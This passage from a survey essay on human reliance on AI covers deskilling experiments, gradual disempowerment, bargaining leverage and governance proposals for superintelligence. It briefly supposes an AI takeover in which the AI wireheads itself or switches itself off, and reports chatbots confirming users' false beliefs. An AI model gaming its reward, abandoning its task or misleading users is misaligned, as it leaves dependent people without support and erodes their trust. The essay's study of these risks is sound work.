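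The operator also lacks a sense of what the system has been doing. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in an emergency can't do this.

Watching the software all day doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers may ask operators to write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. And if a company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than people, no operator can check its decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible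 task".

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training also has to teach general strategies. A company could also make the computer work in a way, and at a speed, that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Where a failure would be too fast for people to handle and no automatic response is reliable enough, she thought nobody should build the process if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

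These remedies are hard to keep up over generations. The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, and Bainbridge reported concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. She based her argument on older studies of industry, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how AI affects people's skills. She also assumed that the machine would leave the hardest cases to people, but transformative AI would handle those too. Lost skills would then matter mainly if people wanted to check the AI's work or if it stopped working altogether.

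### If the AI stops

Growiec and Prettner include the second possibility among the ways an AI takeover could go wrong. They imagine that AI has replaced human-made machines with automated factories and specialised computers that only AI can run, using science that people no longer understand. The AI then stops working. It might have altered itself to receive unlimited reward without doing its job, which researchers call wireheading. Or it might switch itself off because it expects the future to be worse than nothing by its own standard.

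People would have to rebuild with their own hands and brains, and might fall back to a primitive level of technology amid widespread violence. Growiec and Prettner say that whether this is an existential threat depends on the state of the world when the AI stops. If it stopped on its first day in charge, people would still have their old machines and the skills to use them, but after fifty years they might have neither. The formula for p(doom) is cruder, because it treats every AI that can't correct its goals as leading to doom, even if people could recover.

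One reply is that people have depended on farming in this way for thousands of years. Few city dwellers could grow their own food, and most people would starve if farming ended, but hardly anyone regards farming as a mistake. This is a good reply to the claim that dependence is harmful in itself. But there are millions of farmers, and they seldom all fail at once. Growiec and Prettner assume that a single AI will come to dominate the others, and in that case its failure could affect everything at the same time.

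People can also protect themselves by keeping a working substitute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a city's welfare from 100 to 120 units a year but has a 1% chance each year of failing permanently. After a failure, welfare would return to 100 if the city had kept its old grid and trained staff, but would be zero for ten years of rebuilding if it had not. The backup would then save 1,000 units, so keeping it is worth up to 1% of that each year, or 10 units, which is half of what the AI adds.

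Such dependence can be worthwhile, but a backup is expensive, and the people who pay for it may not be the ones who need it. A company that would bear only a tenth of the loss would spend no more than 1 unit a year on the backup, and a competitor that spent nothing could charge less. Governments could require backups, as many do for hospitals, as long as they still have the authority.

### Gradual disempowerment

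In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of economies, cultures and states even if AI keeps working and never rebels. A backup would not prevent this, because it only protects people from a machine that stops. The paper argues that these institutions have served people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions have also needed human work and thought, so they could not neglect people completely. If AI did the work instead, institutions would no longer need people, and people's deliberate influence would weaken.

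About 60% of American national output pays for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. Companies sell coffee to ordinary people because ordinary people earn money. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere, and companies would produce more for whoever had it. Employers and students would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the replacement of workers.

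Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. When it is relative, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. When it is absolute, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and materials.

Beliefs and customs have so far needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. If AI could create, choose and pass on ideas, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human communities to support it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these entered the training data of later models. People could then easily get other companies' models to behave the same way.

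The argument about the state resembles MacAskill's point about rulers who no longer need people to work and fight for them, but it draws on more history. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers became more responsive to their people because they needed them to work, fight and pay taxes. Rulers who live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Tax revenue from AI companies might affect rulers in a similar way. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can now refuse to fire on a crowd.

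Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

The historical claim is only partly right. Slave owners needed the labour of enslaved people and treated them brutally, so being needed does not protect people who can't withhold their work. People can also be treated well without being needed. Rich democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, because pensioners vote and others care about them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions can evidently outlast the needs that helped to create them. But no state has ever been able to do without the work of nearly all its citizens, so these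 examples can't show how long good institutions would survive in a state that could.

### How long people would keep their leverage

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to study what would protect people from an AI that does not care about them. If AI made resources ten times as productive in human hands, people would need only a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before AI. If that tenth were also enough to keep them working, the AI would gain by leaving them that share as long as it would produce less than nine-tenths as much without them. This protection depends on how much the AI needs people, and the AI's power matters only if it reduces that need.

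Once the AI no longer needs people, they can keep their tenth only if they could destroy more than a tenth of what it would otherwise produce. If they can't, they have to rely on the AI caring about them. Bargaining by itself guarantees people only what they would get if the talks failed, and that could be much less than they had before AI.

Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. AI might always need people if new tasks for them keep appearing. If AI has no goals of its own, people are bargaining with whoever controls it. Mohseni also mentions Barnett's opposing argument that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. That is somewhat reassuring, but under Bostrom's resource-seeking argument, an AI could harm people without wishing to.

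Voting might replace the leverage that workers lose. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. These powers are valuable, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence. It judges influence by whether people can in practice shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. A parliament has little real influence over the grid software if it can legally switch it off but doing so would leave the city without power for months. The disempowerment would be permanent only if people also had no realistic way to reverse it, such as building a second system over several years.

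People may also resist long before that point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse, but in Jedlička's view they overlook feedback that would slow it. The Luddites, English textile workers who feared for their livelihoods, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Political systems also differ. The European Union may protect displaced workers better than the United States, and the Chinese government can more tightly control how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore expects several different futures, some with serious conflict, and thinks a uniform slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

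This is a strong objection to the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker reason for confidence. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The writers had bargaining power because the studios still needed them. If Mohseni is right, people who resist early will have much more leverage than those who wait until AI can do their work.

AI could also give people more influence over government. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that it could tell citizens when lawmakers are considering something that affects them, and do some of the work of taking part. Someone with two jobs and no lawyer might then be able to object to a new power line. Palfrey, in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*, grants that AI's speed often saves lives in medicine, but argues that AI can't decide which outcomes are worth pursuing. That claim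 about ability is doubtful, since chatbots readily answer such questions. His better point is that self-government requires citizens to form their own opinions, which they stop doing if they simply accept the machine's. An assistant can increase people's authority by telling them about a vote, but may reduce it by voting for them, even if it predicts their wishes correctly.

### Whether dependence is itself a harm

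The correct account of well-being partly determines how bad dependence is. On a hedonist account, a power grid that never fails is simply a benefit, regardless of who understands it. Deskilling can still cause misery. Bainbridge described the job of watching an automated plant as very boring and very responsible, with no opportunity to gain the skills that the responsibility requires. The misery would end if nobody had to do the job. Losing bargaining power or authority harms people, on this account, only if their lives later become less pleasant. That may be quite likely, because they could not insist on better treatment.

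If well-being means getting what one wants, the harm depends on how much people want to do things for themselves. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. But most people are happy to leave long division to a calculator. Forster's characters have little wish to live differently, so on this account most of them lose little until the Machine breaks down. Many readers will think these characters' lives had gone badly long before that, which is a reason to doubt the account.

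On the objective-list account, lost skill and understanding are harms, but deskilling makes life worse on balance only if people gain nothing of similar value. An operator who no longer balances the grid by hand might learn to design a better one, or have time to raise children and play the cello.

The loss of authority is harder to make up for, but most individuals have little authority to lose. An ordinary citizen has almost no influence over a power grid today, although citizens acting together have a great deal and can replace the people who run it if it serves them badly. A hedonist should value that shared power too, because it helps keep a comfortable life from getting worse.

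## Experiments and field studies of people who rely on AI

Bainbridge used examples from chemical plants and aircraft to argue that people lose the skills a machine takes over. Researchers have now tested whether this happens to students, programmers and doctors who use AI.

Most studies of AI at work measure what people produce while they have it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites studies in which AI helped call-centre workers resolve 15% more problems, consultants complete 12.2% more tasks, and programmers finish an assignment 55.5% faster. The least experienced workers usually gained the most.

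To find out whether people have learned anything from using AI, researchers have to test them again without it. In two studies that Shen and Tamkin cite, the improvement then disappeared. People who had written better Facebook posts and performance reviews with AI did not keep the advantage when they wrote alone. Consultants without technical training lost the data skills they had shown with AI. Losing these gains need not leave anyone worse off than before, but it would be more worrying if people ended up less able than if they had never used AI.

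### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards to protect learning, and a third group had no AI. After the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had practised with GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had AI, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI can harm learning*. A student who would otherwise have scored 60 would get about 50. The safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented most of this harm.

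Bastani and colleagues think students relied on GPT Base for answers they should have worked out themselves. The result for GPT Tutor supports this explanation. Both versions used GPT-4, so the harm depended on how the chatbot helped, not just on whether students had one. But preventing that harm doesn't show that GPT Tutor taught students more than they would have learned without AI.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* also reports that the students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. They therefore had little reason to stop using it, even if it was making them worse at algebra.

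Other evidence from classrooms is similar. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of published studies, concludes that general chatbots can harm critical thinking if students use them without guidance. Microsoft sells AI, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. The education think tank FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, that raises a similar worry but has not yet been peer reviewed.

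AI can also help people learn. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, cite three studies that found gains in particular educational settings, especially where students received examples chosen for them. They suggest that AI tutoring may be most valuable where human tutors are scarce. Even if students learn less from a chatbot than from an hour of hard practice, they may still learn much more than they would without a teacher. They also cite studies of university debating and school mathematics in which the strongest students gained the most from AI, so AI could widen the gap between students even where it helps on average.

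### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin ran a much smaller experiment but recorded how each person used the AI. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half the programmers, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

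The news site InfoQ (2026) reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. It calls the participants mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had programmed for at least seven years. The 17-point gap is about a quarter of the others' score, so it is larger than the 17% loss among the Turkish students. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is nearer 15 points. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred experiments. But with 26 people in each group its size is uncertain, and the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 marks.

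The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although all of its members completed the second task and four people without AI ran out of time. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. People without AI made more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably explains why their lead was largest on debugging questions. Programmers need debugging skills to check code that AI has written.

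Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
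| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the other twelve averaged 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. These programmers chose how to use the assistant, and someone curious about a new library may both ask more questions and remember more of the answers, so we can't conclude from these averages that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations. Bastani and colleagues provide better evidence that how people use AI matters, because they decided which students got the safeguards.

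The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would have lasted. Some of the AI group might have caught up after a week of using Trio at work. In the first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. This unplanned result may be as informative about reliance as the quiz, and it meant Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and check the recordings.

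### Doctors before and after AI

Students and programmers who rely on AI may fail to acquire a skill, and doctors can lose one they have used for decades. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but they switched it off on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, measuring the share in which a doctor found a cancer or at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

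The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors therefore found growths in about one fewer patient in every 17. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed. Doctors found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight afterwards.

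The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to the earlier or later period, and the software was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer growths to find, or busier doctors may have hurried. Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou 2025) that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can greatly affect how much they find. She thinks differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustments.

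The results with AI switched on also raise doubts. Doctors then found growths in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. An earlier trial of the same device reported an increase of about a fifth, which would have raised the rate to about 34%. The doctors may have become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer growths. Budzyń and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them perform worse than usual on days without it. The data don't show which explanation is right, but a change in patients would explain both figures without any loss of skill.

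Results fell most where they had been best. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, so this pattern may partly reflect luck in the first three months.

Two experiments cited by Budzyń and colleagues still give reason to take the fall seriously. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths. In the other, doctors who expected AI help detected fewer breast cancers. But the evidence on colonoscopy is mixed. An editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, reassuring.

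In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that detection without AI fell but argue that this need not be harmful. Doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may practise that skill less and concentrate on exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do next. The change becomes dangerous if nobody keeps the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, much as Bainbridge recommended periods of manual control, and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori rightly described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

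### Handing over beliefs and decisions

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their husband may hand over a decision that should be theirs, even if they lose no skill. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill, such as forgetting how to steer by the stars after adopting satellite navigation, does not by itself count as disempowerment under this definition.

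A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues measured potential rather than actual disempowerment because a conversation rarely shows what a person truly values or does afterwards. A conversation might get a severe rating if the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, or if the user let it make decisions in many parts of their life.

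Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. If people have 100 million chatbot conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues suppose, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for false beliefs.

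The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%), users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and they often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of them had sent a message the chatbot wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

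The narrow confidence intervals around these figures, such as 0.045% to 0.052% for false beliefs, account only for random variation in which conversations were sampled, not for errors by the model that rated them. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would pass unless the test included many severe cases. Anthropic's employees also used the company's own model to judge its product, although they published unflattering results.

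In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of favourable ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where users seemed to have accepted moral judgements that were not their own or acted against their values, probably because many of these users had expressed regret. A company that trained its chatbot only to please users in the moment could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

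Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The chatbot, the people who chose to rate it, or both may have changed, and the data can't separate these causes. There is also no comparison with people who had no chatbot. A friend might have told them, just as wrongly, that their partner was "toxic".

Sharma and colleagues connect these private decisions to gradual disempowerment. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before competing with AI alone. If the human members let the AI's values replace their own, and their teams still win because they work faster, important work could stop reflecting what people want even though people still appear to be doing it.

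### When better AI lowers output

The experiments compare people who have a particular AI with people who do not. Aouad and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask what happens in the long run as the AI gets better. A person's output depends on the total

e + h(s, a)

where e is effort and h(s, a) is the combined contribution of skill, s, and AI assistance, a. Extra units of this total eventually add less output, while each unit of effort costs the person the same. People therefore work until the total reaches a level x*, beyond which more effort is not worthwhile. If skill and AI take the total past x* without any effort, they make none.

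In the full model, people gain skill by making an effort and lose it over time, so better AI raises what a skilled person produces but reduces the number of skilled people. If skill never changed, better AI could not reduce output. It would replace effort at first and then, once people had stopped making an effort, add to output.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that x* is 10, that skill contributes 8 units for a skilled person and none for an unskilled one, and that AI assistance simply adds to this. Output equals the total up to 10, and each unit beyond 10 adds half a unit. A unit of effort costs as much as 0.8 units of output are worth. Each year, 5% of unskilled people become skilled for every unit of effort they make, and 20% of skilled people lose their skill. In the long run, the model gives these results:

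| AI assistance | Effort of an unskilled person | Share of people who are skilled | Average output | Average output minus the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 71% | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 60% | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 7 | 3 | 43% | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| 9 | 1 | 20% | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 0 | Almost none | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 14 | 0 | Almost none | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Improving the AI from 7 to 10 lowers average output by about a tenth, because hardly anyone still learns the skill. Beyond 10, output rises again because the AI alone does more than people would have chosen to do.

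Lower output need not mean that people are worse off. In this example, people produce less between 7 and 10 but also work less, and their welfare (the last column) rises slightly overall, despite a very small fall between 9 and 10. Aouad and colleagues note that this measure of welfare can also fall as AI improves.

The larger danger in the example is that the AI stops. After assistance has been at 10 or above for a long time, almost everyone is unskilled and would need 10 units of effort to produce what they used to. Output minus the cost of effort would drop to 2, compared with 6.6 in a society that had never used AI. The loss would be worse for some kinds of work, such as colonoscopy, which an untrained person can't do even with more effort.

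For output to fall, skill must fade fast enough, and the improvement in AI must slow learning by a larger proportion than it increases a skilled person's lead over an unskilled one. In the example, improving the AI from 9 to 10 stops almost all learning but increases the lead only from 3.5 units to 4. Aouad and colleagues expect the problem to be more likely with new and advanced skills, such as using an unfamiliar software library, than with basic skills that people seldom forget. They first assume that people ignore how today's effort affects tomorrow's skill, but they find that output can also fall when people take this into account. If each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the one before, the result holds in a weaker form.

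Unreliable AI can lower output even if nobody loses any skill. Suppose an AI works nine times in ten, and people must decide how much effort to put in before they know whether it has worked. If its successful answers get better, people will put in less effort, and the result will be worse when the AI fails. Under some conditions, this loss outweighs the gain when it works.

The model helps explain why one study finds that AI helps people and another finds that it harms them, since the two studies may correspond to different rows of the table. Nobody has measured which row programming or medicine is in, though. Aouad and colleagues have shown how better AI could reduce output, but they have not shown that it has.

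### What each design can establish

The experiments on students and programmers assigned AI at random, so a difference in talent or motivation is unlikely to explain why one group learned less. They are good evidence that AI that supplies answers can reduce learning over an hour or a series of practice sessions, but they can't show what happens to someone who uses it for ten years.

The field studies cover ordinary life. Budzyń and colleagues observed experienced doctors over months of work with real patients, and Sharma and colleagues examined what people ask a chatbot when no researcher has set them a task. The drawback is that other causes could explain the results. Budzyń and colleagues suggest randomised crossover trials, which would combine some of the advantages of experiments and field studies. For example, researchers could give AI to half of a group of clinics for a year, withdraw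 it for a month to test the doctors, and then swap the two halves. If detection without AI fell in each half only after its doctors had used AI, a change in patients would be a much less plausible explanation.

Even that trial would work only if researchers could switch the AI off. They measure reliance by taking AI away from some users or by comparing users with people who never had it. If every hospital, school and power grid depended on the same few systems, no one would be left for comparison, and switching the systems off for a test could kill people.

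The people in these studies also lived among others who did not depend on AI. A student who had learned too little algebra could ask a teacher, and a clinic whose doctors had lost skills could hire other doctors. If a whole generation of doctors had trained with AI, there might be nobody to teach them to work without it. The harm to society could then be much greater than the sum of the harms to individuals. It could also be smaller, if governments saw the danger early and paid some people to keep the old skills.

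No study here measures bargaining power, since no test of individual workers can show whether a strike would still have any effect.

### What would still hold for far more capable AI

The finding that people learn less from work they do not do themselves is the most likely to hold for more capable AI, because it depends on how people learn and not on any defect of GPT-4. More capable AI could increase the loss by leaving people less to do. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents, which can finish a whole job with few instructions, than when they use a chat assistant, which makes them think about what to ask.

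People will probably also continue to misjudge how relying on AI affects them. The Turkish students overestimated what they had learned, and Claude's users approved of conversations that may have misled them. A system that made fewer obvious mistakes would give people even fewer warnings. So a future AI's popularity would be poor evidence that it was good for its users, though a company that looked for the harm, as Anthropic did, could try to correct it.

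The sizes of the effects would not carry over, because the 17% loss in mathematics, the six-point fall in detection and the one conversation in 1,300 all depend on particular tasks and on AI that companies have since replaced with better models. Participants in the Trio experiment spent much of their time typing questions that an agent would not need, so the small time saving there does not show that AI barely speeds up programming.

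The lost skills would also matter less often. If AI found every growth in every bowel, a doctor's unaided detection rate would matter only when the AI broke down. The last row of the table in the invented example shows this case, in which people are better off than ever as long as nothing goes wrong.

The remedies might work better with a more capable AI, since it could be a better teacher. But adults whose AI is always available have much less reason to learn than the students in Turkey, who would have to work without the chatbot later. Someone would have to create times when these adults must work without AI, such as the AI-free days that van de Sande and colleagues recommend for hospitals.

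Days without AI would lead doctors to miss more growths if the AI really is better. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found growths in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. If those figures are right, a hospital that switched its AI off for a day would find growths in about eight fewer of every hundred patients it examined. Practice on simulators would avoid this harm.

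## Proposals for who should lead the transition

Writers have proposed several ways to decide whether a company should build a superintelligence, how fast, and for whose benefit. The proposals range from leaving these decisions to companies to handing them to the AI itself.

### What a good arrangement would have to achieve

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) look for criteria that people with very different politics could share. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change whatever policy a person already favours, without defending a theory of justice. For example, someone who now cares little about foreign aid should care more if a rich country could end poverty everywhere for a thousandth of its income.

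| Concern | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Reach safe superintelligence, soon enough for people alive now to benefit; use the best safety techniques; be able to take drastic measures if only they would prevent a global catastrophe; avoid chaos and conflict |
| Allocation | Give everyone who bears the risk a share of the gains; satisfy all aims that cost almost nothing and that few people oppose; avoid needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power |
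| Population | Prevent the mistreatment of digital minds that can feel; control how many new minds people create |
| Process | Decide with wisdom and technical understanding; decide quickly, or slow the technology down; adapt laws and norms to new circumstances |

The first argument for sharing the gains is that everyone bears the risk. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI could die in a catastrophe that a distant company causes, so fairness requires that she also benefit if things go well. The second is that generosity would become easier to afford. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times its size in 2017. Growing that much takes about six doublings, or some sixteen years at the 30% annual growth that Growiec and Prettner consider. It would then matter much more whether the owners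 of that wealth gave anything at all than whether they gave 1% or 10%.

Power should be widely spread for a similar reason. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. But the criteria also include fast decisions and the ability to take drastic measures, which are easier for a strong central authority. Any proposal has to trade these aims against each other. One can see how it does so by asking who decides, on what authority, what prevents abuse, what happens if a rival refuses, and who receives the gains.

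| Proposal | Who decides | Authority | Check on abuse | If a rival refuses | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under an international inspectorate | Companies, within common limits | Agreement among states | Inspections and audits | Other states must enforce the limits | Mostly owners and customers |
| One government's project | National leaders | National law | Courts and elections | A race, or sabotage | Mostly that country |
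| Joint international project | Member states | A treaty | Large majorities and shared off-switches | The rival loses AI trade | Members, and states that cooperate |
| Open global investment | Company boards, under a host government's rules | Corporate law and property rights | Company and government restrain each other | The rival can buy shares or build its own AI | Shareholders and taxpayers |
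| Prohibition | Scientists and the public decide when to lift it | Law and public consent | Nobody has a superintelligence to abuse | Other states must enforce the ban | Users of less powerful AI |
| Decisions by AI | The AI, perhaps within limits | People's idealised wishes, or a constitution | Human power to overrule it, if people keep any | Depends on who controls the AI at the start | Everyone, if it works |

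### Companies under an international inspectorate

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman and two of his co-founders, proposes that companies continue to build AI under an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would supervise every project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could order audits, test safety and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold would need no licence. States might also limit how much the most capable AI may improve each year, or combine the leading projects into one.

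The founders wanted people around the world to decide on the limits democratically, but admitted they did not know how to arrange this. They offered no plan for sharing the gains.

They rejected a complete halt because it would require something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. But enforcing a yearly speed limit would also require inspectors to find secret projects. If inspectors could track chips and electricity well enough to do that, they could probably enforce much of a ban too. A ban would be harder to enforce because developers would have more reason to cheat, but the difficulty is of the same kind.

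Inspectors can't compel a state to obey. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. An inspectorate for AI could similarly warn the world about a rival that refused to comply, but other governments would have to stop that rival.

### One government's project

Some writers want the United States government to lead, as it did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a start-up cannot protect superintelligent AI from foreign spies or safely command it. He also argued that a government could do more to protect it, and that a large lead over rivals would give researchers time to make it safe.

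Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the Manhattan Project is also a warning. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. Elections and parliamentary oversight can't do much to restrain a project that voters and most legislators don't know about. Even if these checks worked perfectly, the 95.8% of the world's people who are not American would have no vote.

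A rival government would have reason to race, steal the technology or attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could deter a bid for dominance. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would expect to lose its security whether or not the rival controlled the system. It would therefore sabotage the project, starting with covert action and cyberattacks and bombing data centres if necessary. Because every state could expect this, none should try to win outright. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

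Critics doubt that a state could tell in time that its rival was close to succeeding. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see, but this kind requires a state to strike before its rival succeeds. Satellites can spot new data centres but not new algorithms. If software improved as fast as Chan and colleagues think possible, the state might have only months to notice and act.

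Sabotage might also fail, because developers can copy a model to another site and rebuild a damaged data centre. And a leader may not bomb American or Chinese territory for fear of starting a nuclear war, so the rival may not believe the threat. But even a modest chance of attack gives a government reason to prefer an agreement with inspections to racing ahead. The argument is therefore a stronger case against one government trying to lead alone than for the idea that mutual threats would keep the peace.

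### A joint international project

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar chose a less warlike precedent, Intelsat, an organisation that states founded to build a global network of communications satellites. Its members invested in it, earned a return, and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The United States dominated it at first, but other countries gained influence over time.

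MacAskill turned this into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the training of frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to develop transformative AI and fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring the technology sooner, but he thinks a decisive lead is worth it because the project could then slow down or stop at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it.

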